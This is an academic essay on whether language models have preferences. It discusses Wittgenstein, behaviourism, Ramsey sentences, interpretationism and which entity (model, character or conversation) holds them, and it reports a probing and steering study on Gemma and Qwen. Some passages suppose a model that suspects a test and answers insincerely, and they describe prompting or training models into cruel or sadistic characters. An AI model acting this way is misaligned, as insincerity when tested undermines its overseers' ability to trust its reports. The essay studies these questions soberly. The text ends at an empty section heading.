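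It is harder still to accept for a language model. If someone asks why we should believe a model that says it would rather write the metaphors, we can't answer that this is just how we use the word "prefer", because we have no settled practice of using the word for models. According to section 441, people express wishes spontaneously because of both their nature and their training. A language model has learned from an enormous number of wishes that people have expressed, but it never cried or reached for things, so its words didn't replace any such behavior. Its developers may also have trained it to say that it has no preferences.

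Wright also argues that we can't treat someone as sincere and competent yet always unreliable about what she believes, hopes and intends, because we would then no longer be thinking of her as a subject with such attitudes. We can still discount a particular denial if doing so makes better sense of what the speaker does. For example, GPT-4o may deny that it values people in one country above people in another when its forced choices imply that it does. But a researcher who disregards everything a model says about its preferences, and then tells us from its choices what it really wants, seems to do what Wright rules out. She can avoid the problem by using "prefers" as Wang and colleagues do, for a stable disposition to choose, but then she can no longer suggest that she has found out what the model really wants.

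### Whether a machine could think

In section 359, Wittgenstein asks whether a machine could think or be in pain. He replies by asking whether the human body is such a machine, and says it surely comes as close as possible to being one. When his opponent insists in the next section that a machine can't think, he denies that this is an empirical statement. We say only of human beings, and of what is like them, that they think, though he adds that we also say it of dolls and no doubt of spirits. In section 281 he says much the same about sensations, and there the likeness that matters is in behaviour.

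These remarks don't exclude machines, but they leave open how much likeness is enough, and in what respects. When a language model discusses poetry, it is more like us than a fly is. But Wittgenstein says that when we look at a wriggling fly, pain seems to get a foothold that it couldn't get on a stone, and a language model has no body that moves as the fly's does. In some circumstances, it may be natural to say that a model wants to finish a poem but not that it is in pain.

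Tiuninas (2025), in *The Hard Problems of AI*, goes further. He argues that we go wrong about AI consciousness because we imagine it as an object in a "private arena" that only the system itself can observe. He takes Wittgenstein's beetle to show that nothing in such an arena has any bearing on how we apply the word "conscious" to others. He adds that words like "conscious" and "agency" are vague, with no set of necessary and sufficient conditions to discover. He compares asking whether an AI system is conscious to asking whether a submarine swims. In his view, the only meaningful question left is how best to think of such systems, and he expects that people will eventually find it so convenient to call them conscious that no one will seriously ask whether they are.

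Tiuninas takes the beetle further than Wittgenstein does. He says that for someone else to be in pain effectively means only that they act in ways that lead us to attribute pain. Wittgenstein, however, agrees that pain-behaviour with pain differs from pain-behaviour without it, and asks what greater difference there could be. Vagueness also doesn't turn every question into one of convenience. "Bald" is vague, but a man with a full head of hair isn't bald, even if it would be convenient to say he is. Similarly, if a model stops picking metaphors when we swap the order of the options, its earlier picks gave us no good reason to say that it preferred metaphors, however convenient that description might be.

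Tiuninas quotes Wittgenstein's advice to say what we choose, as long as it doesn't keep us from seeing the facts. In the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein adds that once we see the facts, there is much we will not say.

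## Functionalist and interpretationist replies

Functionalists and interpretationists agree with Wittgenstein that a preference isn't an object in a private container. Unlike Tanney, they think something makes it true that a person or machine has a preference. Functionalists think this is a state with the right causes and effects, while interpretationists think it is the fact that the best overall account of the system's behaviour includes that preference. Both views are easiest to understand by seeing why the simplest kind of behaviourism fails.

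### The circle in simple behaviourism

Simple behaviourism has trouble defining desires by choices, because an assistant's choices also depend on its beliefs. Suppose a behaviourist says that an assistant wants to write a poem if and only if it is disposed to choose "poem" when someone offers it. An assistant that wants to write a poem, but believes that the researchers have swapped the labels, will choose "spreadsheet". The behaviourist can add "provided it believes that choosing 'poem' leads to a poem", but then she has used belief to define desire. She has the same trouble if she starts with belief. If she says that the assistant believes it will rain if and only if it would say so when asked, she overlooks an assistant that believes it will rain but wants to hide its opinion.

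According to Schlosser's *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable* (2020), most philosophers regard this circle as behaviourism's worst problem. One reply is to treat the awkward cases as interference. Suppose a sorcerer would put a protective coating on a fragile glass whenever someone was about to strike it. The glass is still fragile, although it wouldn't break. Similarly, the secretive assistant might still be disposed to say that it will rain, even though it wouldn't say so. Schlosser objects that a desire to keep quiet can stop someone from saying what she believes, and that this is part of what belief and desire are, so a definition that treats it as outside interference is incomplete.

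Ramsey's method for measuring belief and desire avoids the circle by assuming a theory of how they combine to produce choices, then solving for both together instead of defining either on its own. Three years later, he described a similar device for theories in general.

### Ramsey sentences

In "Theories", written in 1929, Ramsey asked what a scientific theory tells us about the world when some of its terms stand for things nobody can observe. He suggested replacing each of those terms with a variable and putting "there are" in front of the whole theory. Anything we add later has to go inside the same sentence. He compared such additions to the sentences in a story that begins "Once upon a time", which aren't complete statements by themselves.

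Here is a very small theory about a woman and her umbrella:

1. Dark clouds overhead tend to make her believe that it will rain.
2. Having a cold tends to make her want to stay dry.
3. If she believes that it will rain and wants to stay dry, she tends to take an umbrella.

If we replace the belief with x and the desire with y, we get:

There are states x and y such that dark clouds tend to put her in x, having a cold tends to put her in y, and being in both tends to make her take an umbrella.

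Let T(x, y) stand for everything after "such that". We can then define the belief:

She believes that it will rain if and only if ∃x∃y (T(x, y) and she is in x).

The symbol ∃ means "there is". To define the desire, we change the last x to y. The right-hand side mentions clouds, colds and umbrellas, but no beliefs or desires, so the definition is no longer circular.

The third clause wouldn't have been enough by itself, because both states play the same part in it and we could swap x and y without changing it. We can tell which state is the belief from the clauses about clouds and colds. A realistic theory would need many more clauses, including some about how beliefs lead to other beliefs.

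David Lewis developed Ramsey's idea into a general way of defining terms in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), and applied it to the mind in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972). In the later paper, a detective explains that three people, X, Y and Z, conspired to murder Mr Body, and says what each did. If we then learn that Plum, Peacock and Mustard did those things, we know who X, Y and Z are. Lewis thought that our everyday platitudes about belief, desire and pain describe roles in the same way, and that science could discover which states fill them.

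### Behaviourists can use the same device

Schlosser argues that behaviourists can use Ramsey sentences to escape the circle. Philosophers have generally assumed that only functionalists can, because the variables stand for internal states. But philosophers who study dispositions now commonly refer to a disposition's causal basis, the property that produces the behaviour. For example, a glass is fragile because of its molecular structure. Causal bases can also interfere with each other. A tired man who has drunk too much coffee may stay awake, although he is still disposed to fall asleep when tired. So a behaviourist can let x and y stand for the causal bases of dispositions to behave, and use the functionalist's Ramsey sentence word for word.

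Schlosser concludes that functionalism and behaviourism differ over representation. Functionalists can treat x as a state with the content that it will rain, but behaviourists can't. He then gives two arguments against behaviourism. The first is that a woman can intend to move to another town before she has any idea how to do it. Moving to another town isn't a particular type of behaviour, so he thinks no disposition to behave could give her intention its content. The second is that people talk to themselves silently, and silent speech is neither behaviour nor a disposition.

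The argument about moving isn't very convincing. The woman is presumably disposed to look twice at an advertisement for flats in other towns, and to start making plans when she has a free evening. A Ramsey sentence can include these dispositions. The argument about silent speech is harder to answer in the case of people. It has less force for language models that write out their reasoning, because the model produces that text whether or not the user sees it.

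Even if behaviourists can use the device, they must concede that there are internal states and that these cause the choices. They can still avoid any claim about feelings or representations, and so can functionalists. Schlosser counts functionalism as a representationalist view, but the Ramsey sentence above requires only that clouds tend to cause x and that x helps to produce umbrella-taking, not that x represents rain.

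### The functionalist reply to Wittgenstein

Wittgenstein distrusted the step of saying that there are mental states while leaving their nature open. Functionalists take this step deliberately, but they can say exactly what they are leaving open. For them, a preference for metaphors is whatever state of the model plays a certain role: it arises in certain circumstances and helps to make the model pick metaphors. Anyone can learn what this role is, so the definition doesn't refer to an object that only the model can observe. It also doesn't assume any particular mechanism, so the state could be a pattern spread over millions of weights.

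Functionalists can also answer Wittgenstein's beetle argument. If "pain" means whatever makes people cry out and look for a bandage, then it matters whether there is anything in the box. They can agree with him that a formula coming into someone's head isn't understanding, because it may not enable that person to continue the series. On their view, understanding is the lasting state that enables someone to continue it.

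However, a claim that begins "there are states x and y such that" would be false if no such states existed. Wittgenstein imagined a man who recognises someone he met years ago, although the meeting left no trace in his nervous system. No state connects the meeting with the recognition, so it seems a functionalist must say that the man doesn't remember.

A follower of Wittgenstein would say that he obviously does remember, and that functionalists have mistaken the rules for using a word for a theory. On this view, "people who want something tend to try to get it" is a criterion that children learn as part of learning the word "want", not a hypothesis about a hidden cause. When someone reaches for an apple, we are entitled to say that she wants it, and we needn't take this back if we find that no single state caused the reaching.

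This seems right about most everyday uses of "want". But our criteria depend on some assumptions about causes. If we discovered that a hidden operator was steering Rudolfo, the alien tax lawyer, we would stop saying he wanted to win his cases, however hard he seemed to try. So we assume his actions come from him, but we needn't assume he has a separate state for each want. A functionalist could settle for this weaker assumption, but she would lose the separate variables for belief and desire that let her avoid the circularity.

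### Lewis, Davidson and Dennett on interpretation

Interpretationists avoid the circularity without needing separate internal states. They ask which whole set of beliefs and desires makes the best sense of the system, instead of defining beliefs and desires one at a time.

In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), Lewis described the task of working out what a man called Karl believes, desires and means by his words, given every fact about Karl as a physical system. The philosopher David Chalmers discusses this task in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and points out that Davidson's version, from 1973, is harder because the interpreter knows only how the person behaves. Lewis's interpreter could also use facts about what is inside Karl's head.

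Many sets of beliefs and desires would fit Karl's behaviour, so Lewis added principles for choosing between them. One requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. Another, the principle of charity, requires that he mostly believe and want what would be reasonable for someone with his life history and evidence. For example, if Karl is standing in a downpour, we should normally take him to believe that it is raining.

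Davidson extended Ramsey's method to cover meaning. After running choice experiments with Suppes, he came to think that the experiments took the subject's understanding of the offers for granted. If someone thinks that "proofreading" means writing verse, her choices will give us the wrong utilities for both tasks. Davidson therefore treated meaning as a third unknown, alongside belief and desire. His evidence was which of two sentences a speaker would prefer to be true, and he thought we could discover this without knowing what either sentence meant. With Jeffrey's version of decision theory, enough of these preferences give a utility and a credence for each sentence, though the numbers are less tightly fixed than Ramsey's. We can then work out what the sentences mean by seeing what changes the credences. If a woman's credence in "Es regnet" jumps whenever it starts to rain, the sentence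 probably means that it is raining. This works only if we charitably assume that she is usually right about the weather.

His third unknown is unavoidable with language models because they receive options only as text. A model that picks "You receive a kayak" may prefer getting a kayak, or it may just prefer the more cheerful sentence.

Dennett emphasised prediction. We could try to predict a chess computer's next move from the physics of its circuits, which he called the physical stance, or from how its program is meant to work, the design stance. It is usually much easier to take the intentional stance, which means assuming that the computer wants to win and working out its best move. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report, Dennett thought that anything whose behaviour we can predict well in this way is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word".

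The view may seem to make beliefs and desires too easy to have, since we could predict that an apple will fall by saying that it wants to reach the ground. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, answer this with three tests of an explanation. Its predictions must be accurate enough, cover many circumstances that we can specify independently, and be easy to work out. The apple's desire fails the second test, because we can tell when an apple wants to fall only by seeing it fall. A person's desire for coffee does much better, because it lets us predict that she will stop after several cups and may want another tomorrow, which nobody could work out from atomic physics.

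### How many rival interpretations are left

Simplicity couldn't rule out three readings of the assistant that translates letters well but leaves out the postscripts. It might follow a habit with no aims, it might perfectly maximise a reward for doing whatever it does, or it might want to leave letters untranslated and be bad at getting what it wants.

Dennett's test, by contrast, concerns what we can work out in practice. We can quickly make a good prediction about the next letter from "It is trying to translate letters", but we can't predict anything from "It does whatever it does" unless we already have the full list of what the assistant does. Ease of prediction therefore counts against the habit and the perfect maximiser, but not against the reversed reading, on which the assistant does the opposite of what would get it what it wants. That reading is nearly as easy to use as the natural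 one and gives the same predictions. We need charity to exclude it, because it makes the assistant extremely irrational.

Besides charity about reasons, we need charity about what it is reasonable to want. If we only had to interpret the assistant as being as rational as possible, we would interpret it as the perfect maximiser, which never makes a mistake. Even with both kinds of charity, we can't tell whether the assistant overlooks postscripts or has no wish to translate them, since neither is unreasonable.

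Charity also helps with the two assistants that disagree about rain but always make the same choices. One has a credence of 0.25 in rain and cares about its work equally in all weathers, while the other has a credence of 0.5 and cares less about its work when it rains. If their only evidence is a reliable forecast of a 25 per cent chance, a credence of 0.25 is reasonable, so charity favours that interpretation. This improves on using choices alone, because it also takes account of what the assistant has seen. Charity helps less if the assistants disagree about whether the conversation is a test, because it is much less clear what credence would be reasonable. We could ask the assistant how likely it thinks a test is, but we would have to assume that its answer was sincere, and an assistant that suspected a test might have a reason to be insincere.

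We can appeal to naturalness when an interpretation includes preferences that change at an arbitrary point, such as when a list reaches forty words. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis argued that some contents are more eligible than others to be what people believe and desire, because the properties they involve are more natural. This breaks ties between interpretations that fit equally well. But if engineers have trained a model to switch preferences on a certain date, its dispositions after that date fit only an interpretation that includes the switch, however unnatural it is.

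Interpretation therefore excludes many of the rivals, but it relies on what the system has seen, what it says, which properties are natural, and our standards of reasonableness, as well as on its choices. In Davidson's and Dennett's versions, it still involves no claim about particular internal states. But it makes an AI system's preferences depend partly on what would be reasonable for something with its history. We know much less about that than about what is reasonable for Karl, who has been hungry and has stood in the rain, because a language model has mostly processed text.

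### A machine that looks everything up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine whose programmers have written down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and types the next line. Its replies are as sensible as a person's, but Block thought it was no more intelligent than a toaster.

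Nobody could build it. With just ten sensible choices for each word, there are 10³⁰⁰ sensible conversations of 300 words, and the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The example is still relevant, because a theory of what belief is should apply to things we can't build, as it does to Rudolfo.

The machine clearly counts against simple behaviourism, which implies that the machine has beliefs and desires like ours. It also causes trouble for interpretationism. Lederman and Mahowald say that treating ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, as a lookup table explains its behaviour better than beliefs and desires do, because it predicts ELIZA's mistakes. Block's machine makes no mistakes of that kind, and its table is far too long for us to read and use for predictions. By their three tests, we should therefore explain the machine's replies with beliefs and desires, at least for an hour.

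An interpretationist could accept this conclusion, or she could reply that the machine is like Rudolfo with his hidden operator, since each line it types depends on the programmers' thoughts about that specific line. I find this reply more convincing, but it relies on facts about how the machine produces its behaviour, as well as on the behaviour itself. Lewis's interpreter can use such facts, but Davidson's can't.

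Functionalists can say that the machine lacks the right states. If a person stops believing that it will rain, this changes what she would say in countless possible conversations, whereas we could change one stored line in the machine without changing any of the others. Nothing in the machine combines with different desires to produce different replies, as a belief does. Schlosser's behaviourist can say the same.

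A language model can't be a table that stores a separate reply to every prompt. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows about 10⁸⁶ different 20-word prompts, and even a model with a trillion weights couldn't store that many replies, so it has to use the same weights for many different prompts.

### Spartans who never show pain

In *Brains and Behavior*, published in the 1960s, Putnam imagined a community of "super-Spartans" whose ideals forbid them to show pain. The adults have learned never to wince or cry out, though they will still say calmly that something hurts. In a more extreme version, they won't even admit that. Putnam thought they could still be in pain, so pain can't be a disposition to wince and cry out.

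This objection works against simple behaviourism. But someone who defines mental states with a Ramsey sentence can easily reply that pain tends to cause wincing unless it combines with a strong enough desire to hide it. Both a functionalist and Schlosser's behaviourist can give this reply.

Interpretationists can make sense of the calmer Spartans from what they say. The extreme Spartans are harder to interpret, because nothing they do while they keep their ideals reveals their pain. An interpreter could still consider what they would do if they gave up their ideals. She could also reply that her theory covers only beliefs and desires, whereas pain is a feeling. But we can change the example so that the Spartans hide a desire for the pain to stop. The extreme Spartans therefore count against an interpretationism that considers only actual behaviour, but not against one that also considers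 dispositions.

A language model could be something like a super-Spartan. Suppose a model has a preference for metaphors, and developers train it to pick evenly between all tasks. It may have lost the preference, or it may have kept it along with something that cancels its effects. Developers might train the model again to see whether the preference comes back, but if it did, the new training might have created it.

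### The Zen monk

In *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek argued against reducing degrees of belief to preferences. They imagined a Zen monk who has degrees of belief but is indifferent to everything. If such a monk is possible, having a degree of belief can't just be having certain preferences.

Ramsey's method cannot measure the monk's credence in rain. The monk values the poem and the spreadsheet equally, so he is indifferent between all the offers we can make him, and Ramsey's formula for a credence becomes zero divided by zero. This happens whether his credence is 0.25 or 0.9.

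We can't rely on asking the monk how likely he thinks rain is. Answering is an action, and if he is really indifferent to everything, he doesn't care whether he answers truthfully or at all. His case therefore counts against behaviourism and also against interpretationists who rely on a person's actual preferences.

Elliott defends Ramsey's approach in *Betting Against the Zen Monk*, and his functionalist reading of Ramsey suggests an answer to the example. A credence's role includes how it would combine with any possible set of desires, not just the monk's indifference. If the monk had our assistant's desires, he would value translation exactly as much as "poem if it rains, spreadsheet if not". His credence therefore has its usual role even though he has no desires for it to combine with.

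One could object that a monk who began to care about things might also change his mind about the rain, as the sorcerer's glass changes just before someone strikes it. Functionalists can avoid this objection by defining a credence by what the state typically does in creatures like the monk, most of whom have desires. This works well for monks, but it is unclear which other systems are enough like an AI system to show what its states typically do.

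### Interpreting a language model

Lederman and Mahowald apply interpretationism to language models by considering a rival view, on which a model, like a library or a photocopier, only passes on what people have written. They think this view can explain more than one might expect. A photocopied "Shakespeare" refers to the poet because it is causally connected to the original. Even a new sentence can inherit its meaning in this way, since whether a model produces intelligible text depends on whether it was trained on intelligible text.

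The rival view has more difficulty explaining new names. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for them and describe their life. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who helped to lead the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but nobody had used it for him in the model's training text. Lederman and Mahowald consider whether the intentions of the people who trained, built or prompted the model, or read its answer, could explain this, and find problems with each. The model's own intention to refer to Robespierre would explain it, which they treat as some evidence that the model has intentions.

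Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, use the same premise to reach the opposite conclusion. They agree that literal meaning requires certain intentions, but argue that language models can't plausibly have them, so what models write has no literal meaning. The example of Marion Starlight will therefore persuade only people who are already fairly sure that the name refers to someone.

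Lederman and Mahowald's other argument depends less on meaning. Suppose we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history. It may then say that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. It is far easier to explain these answers by supposing that the model believes Lu is a professor than by citing its training data and weights, from which nobody can predict much. Even made-up answers can fit the pattern. If the model invents the claim that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. But if its answers about everything were wildly inconsistent, an interpretationist would have to say that it had no beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald don't expect research on the inside of models to undermine their explanation, any more than brain science undermines such explanations of what people do. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic)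 Needs Behavior* (2026), Friedman and Duede similarly argue that methods for finding beliefs and desires inside models are too fragile, and that we should base claims about them on behaviour.

These examples mostly concern belief, but the same tests apply to preferences, sometimes with unexpected results. In the earlier example, a model slightly prefers one task, but position affects its picks far more. "It takes the task it prefers" predicts about 50 per cent of its picks across the two orders, while "It takes whichever task comes first" predicts about 99 per cent. An interpreter should use the second description, and would have no reason to mention the task until she had corrected for position.

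It is also hard to say what a model wants from a conversation. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, points out that people answer questions for reasons, such as wanting to help. We can suppose that the model wants to help too, or that it wants to write what a helpful assistant would write. The two desires lead to the same answer almost every time. They would lead to different answers if the model thought a typical helpful assistant would make a mistake that the model could avoid, but then we would need to know what the model thought.

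In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2026), Chalmers says that language models are at least "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, and sets aside whether these are genuine beliefs and desires. A system has a quasi-desire if we can interpret its behaviour as expressing the corresponding desire. Interpretationists define desire itself this way, but Chalmers does not claim that the definition tells us what desire really is. Quasi-desires are enough for predicting what a model will choose, but someone who wants to know whether a model's welfare matters will have to ask whether its quasi-desires are also genuine desires.

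Simon Goldstein thinks we needn't be so cautious. In a comment on the blog pauldfr, he describes a view he and Lederman call "objective interpretationism". For him, whether tectonic plates exist depends on whether the best geological theory includes them, and nobody calls them "as if" plates. Whether a system has beliefs and desires likewise depends on whether the best theory of its behaviour includes them. He adds that having them doesn't require structured internal representations. The comparison helps show why interpretation needn't be a matter of convenience. But geologists can also drill into a plate, and a critic could say this is why we are so confident that plates are real.

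### The model, the character or the conversation

Before we interpret an AI system, we have to decide which entity we are interpreting. According to Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), Chalmers considers four candidates: the model itself, the hardware that runs it, a "virtual instance" of the model that may run on several machines, and a "thread", which follows a conversation from one piece of hardware to the next. He favours the thread. Goldstein similarly assigns beliefs and desires to agents that correspond roughly to conversations, and thinks it is a mistake to look for a single set for the whole model.

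The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks there is no lasting agent in a conversation with an AI system. One reply may come from a data centre in Vancouver, the next from Virginia and the next from Texas. Only a record of the text links them, so he regards the companion who seems to be present throughout as an illusion. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, reply that the character exists in the conversation, not inside any one copy of the model. In their view, any number of copies can take part, as long as the character's later states depend on its earlier ones in the right way. For example, if the user tells the Assistant off for being condescending, it may apologise more readily later.

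Keeling and Street admit that we can't credit every character with a mind. They imagine a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a rambling bard. Callum can predict what Roberta will do next by asking what the queen wants. But he can predict it equally well by asking what Roberta wants and how she thinks the queen would behave. This second method still works if Roberta steps out of character. The queen and the bard therefore have no minds of their own, because crediting them with minds would explain nothing that Roberta's and Callum's minds don't already explain.

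By the same test, we should ask whether the language model is a mind that plays the Assistant, as Roberta plays the queen. Keeling and Street think it isn't, because many copies of a model, or different models, may produce one character. They also cite evidence from Marks and colleagues that, outside conversations with a user, trained models behave much like models that have had only their initial training, and that we can't make psychological sense of what they produce there. Nor does the Assistant exist only in the user's imagination, like Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*. Two castaways who separately guessed Wilson's moods to predict what he would do would have no reason to agree, but two users who disagree about whether the Assistant will refuse a request can make the request and see who was right.

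Their argument shows that we can correct our predictions about the Assistant, but we can also correct predictions about the model. A tendency to pick whichever option comes first may persist whichever character the model is playing. If so, it is simpler to attribute it to the model. If a liking for metaphors disappears when the prompt calls up a different character, it belongs to the original character. An interpretationist can therefore attribute some tendencies to the model and others to a character.

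What counts as the agent matters for Ramsey's method. In the opening example, the model picked metaphors in 95 of a hundred separate conversations. If each conversation is its own agent, the researcher has observed a hundred agents making one choice each. If the prompts were identical and each agent began its response with the letter of its choice, the agents were practically the same until the software drew a token, so the five picks of alphabetizing don't show that five agents had different tastes. If the agents wrote out their reasoning first, some of them may have come to prefer alphabetizing.

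Ramsey's method requires many choices from a single agent. A researcher could make all her offers in one conversation, but the earlier offers and answers would stay in the text and might influence the later ones. If she uses a new conversation for each offer, she has to assume that all the agents have the same utilities and credences. That may be reasonable for copies of one model with the same instructions, but she would be using one answer from each copy to measure what they have in common.

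## What evidence from inside a model adds

When a company publishes a model's weights, a researcher can record the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer, as well as the answer itself, and change those numbers to see whether the answer changes. Representationalists have the clearest reason to want this evidence, because they think a preference is something inside the model.

### What a representation would explain

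On the representationalist view, an assistant prefers the poem to the spreadsheet if it has an internal state that represents the poem as better and helps cause its choice. In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) defend this kind of view about belief and assume that other attitudes, such as desire, work similarly.

The best argument for the view is that it explains why choices stay consistent in new cases. Suppose we tell the assistant that "task 7" is a poem, and it picks task 7. It makes the same choice when we put the offer in French, and it accepts a longer spreadsheet if a poem comes with it. Then something makes it like poems less, and all these choices change at once. This pattern would be a remarkable coincidence if each choice came from a separate disposition, but we should expect it if they all depend on one representation of poems as good, combined with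 whatever the assistant has learned about each offer.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum make the same kind of argument about thought in general. The thoughts that tigers have stripes and that tigers are orange share a part, which explains how people can recombine ideas freely. People can also believe, doubt, hope for or want the same thing, because these attitudes are different relations to one representation. This is an inference to the best explanation, not a proof, because Block's machine would make equally coherent choices using a separately stored line for each case.

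### Schwitzgebel's answer

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defends the opposing view in *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022). He holds that to believe there is beer in the fridge is to be disposed to act, feel and reason as people with that belief typically do. The believer goes to the fridge when she wants a beer, is surprised if there is none, and is ready to conclude that there is beer in the house. His *A Dispositional Approach to the Attitudes* (2012) extends the view to attitudes other than belief.

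This view is broader than behaviourism, since the dispositions include feelings and inferences. It also allows preferences to come in degrees. A language model that reliably picked poems but felt nothing about them would have only some of the dispositions that make up a preference for poems, so Schwitzgebel could say it sort of prefers them.

He has two main reasons for his view. The first is that dispositions are what we care about when we ask what someone believes. He thinks an alien like Rudolfo should count as a believer, whatever its architecture, if it acts, reacts and thinks to itself exactly as a believer would.

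Schwitzgebel's second reason is that the representationalist's picture of the mind is probably too simple. When the assistant picks the poem, it might represent poems as good, or short creative tasks as good, or this poem as better than that spreadsheet. It is hard to say which representations cause the choice, a difficulty he calls the Problem of Causal Specification in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* A representationalist could reply that a system represents poems as good whenever it has the right dispositions, but then her view differs from Schwitzgebel's only in wording. If she instead commits to a particular architecture, cognitive scientists may find that minds don't have it.

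In an earlier post, *dispositionalism vs representationalism* (2016), Schwitzgebel says he would abandon dispositionalism if we could point to the exact structure that people have when they believe their daughter is at school.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum object that dispositions don't explain enough. In one experiment they describe, some people had to make a pile of spades and clubs from playing cards, and others a pile of cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts. The two piles contain the same cards, but people were slower and made more mistakes with the negative instruction. A representationalist can say that these sorters recognised a spade as a spade and then had to translate this into "not a diamond and not a heart". A dispositionalist can count slow sorting as another disposition, but that doesn't explain why it happens. Representations also help with Piper's point that someone may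 want to meet a novelist but not want to meet her own neighbour, even though the neighbour is the novelist. She may have two representations of the woman without knowing that they represent the same person.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also object that a disposition can't cause anything by itself. A fragile glass breaks only when something hits it, and presumably its structure is what makes it break. If the dispositionalist says that beliefs likewise cause actions through some underlying structure, she has to say what that structure is. They think representations are the only good candidate, because no particular brain areas correspond to particular beliefs.

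Schwitzgebel can accept that representations explain people's dispositions and still say that having a belief consists in having the dispositions. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that if representations explain the dispositions, belief consists in the representations. This disagreement is partly about how to use the word "belief", and no experiment will settle it. But researchers can investigate whether a model contains a state that explains its choices across new cases.

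### A vector fitted to choices

Gilg and colleagues looked for such a state in Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B. They collected 6,000 tasks, including real user requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests, and offered them to each model two at a time. They then fitted a utility μ to each task, following Mazeika and colleagues' approach.

As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers updates a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In Gemma the list has 5,376 numbers. Gilg and colleagues recorded the activations near the end of each task's description, before the model began to reply, and trained a linear probe on 4,000 of the tasks. A linear probe is a simple formula,

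predicted μ = w · x + b,

where x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a constant. To get the prediction, we multiply each activation by its weight and add up the results. The list w also defines a direction in the space of possible activations, which Gilg and colleagues call the preference vector.

The predictions for tasks left out of the training correlated with the fitted utilities at about 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen, where 1 would be perfect. A probe could do well just by learning which topics are popular, so Gilg and colleagues also left out one topic at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the missing topic. The correlations fell only to 0.83 and 0.87. They also trained a probe on the output of a program that encodes the content of a text and had no part in the choices. That probe did worse, so the models' activations seem to contain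 information about the choices that isn't simply in the wording of the tasks.

The next tests changed what the model preferred while keeping the task fixed. When Gilg and colleagues added a sentence such as "you adore cheese" to the prompt, the change in the probe's score for tasks about cheese correlated closely with the change in how often the model picked them (r ≈ 0.95). The correlation was nearly as strong when the prompt set up conflicting preferences, such as when a model told that it loved cheese but found mathematics tedious was given a maths problem about cheese. In another test, they changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography to introduce a new interest. Out of 50 tasks, the one that matched the new interest had the largest increase in probe score in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen.

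They then told the models to be Damien Kross, a character who enjoys cruelty. They took 500 harmful tasks, paired each with a harmless one on the same topic, and supplied replies that carried out the requests, as though the model had written them. With no character in the prompt, Gemma's probe scored the harmful versions 4.52 lower on average. With Kross in the prompt, it scored them 1.15 higher. The probe on the text encoder scored the harmful versions lower in both cases, by 3.23 without Kross and 1.01 with him. Gemma's reversal is interesting because its probe was fitted to the Assistant's choices, not the cruel character's. The reversal was clear only in Gemma, and only at the end of the supplied reply. In Qwen, and at the end of the user's request in both models, the gap shrank towards zero without changing sign.

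All these results could hold even if the model made no use of what the probe detects. Gilg and colleagues tested this by changing the activations directly, which is called steering. While Gemma read a pair of tasks, they added a multiple of the vector to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. At a strength of 6 per cent of the activations' average size, Gemma chose the boosted task about 99 per cent of the time. When they reversed the signs, it chose that task about 1 per cent of the time. Random vectors of the same size had no effect. They ran each of the 150 pairs in both orders, so a bias towards the first option can't explain the result. They acknowledge that they settled on the range of strengths after seeing some of the results.

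Boosting or lowering only one task had a weaker and more uneven effect. When both tasks were harmless, lowering one made Gemma reliably choose the other, but boosting one made Gemma only slightly more likely to choose it. Gilg and colleagues suggest this is because Gemma already rates most harmless tasks highly.

Steering failed in Qwen. The same method moved its choices by at most 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma, even though the probe's predictions were slightly better in Qwen than at the layer steered in Gemma. The test covered only ten pairs, and Qwen may need a different method because it sends different tokens through different parts of the network. Still, the result is a reason not to infer that a model uses information just because a probe can find it.

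### The same vector in other characters

Gilg and colleagues also gave Gemma six characters, including the cruel one, a mathematician and a slacker, and measured each one's utilities separately. The vector predicted all six characters' preferences better than the Assistant's own utilities did, which suggests that it captures more than what the Assistant likes. For example, the cruel character's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the Assistant's utilities and +0.24 with the predictions of the Assistant's probe, although a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation.

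Steering with the Assistant's vector worked in every character, moving the average chance of picking the boosted task from about 5 to about 95 per cent. Boosting a harmless task made even the cruel character choose it over a harmful one, which went against its instructions, so the vector doesn't just make Gemma follow them more closely.

If one underlying agent plays all the characters, probes trained on different characters might all lean towards a single set of preferences. Gilg and colleagues found instead that each probe leaned towards the preferences of the character they had trained it on. The characters seem to share some machinery for ranking options but rank them differently.

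This sharing may not extend to characters trained into the weights. When Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen to be a sadist, the Assistant's probe scored −0.10 at predicting the sadist's preferences, and the sadist's probe scored +0.05 at predicting the Assistant's, so neither was much use for predicting the other character. But in the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, a probe from the ordinary model did better than the simple comparison for all eleven trained characters they tested.

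### A representation of value, or a handle on choices?

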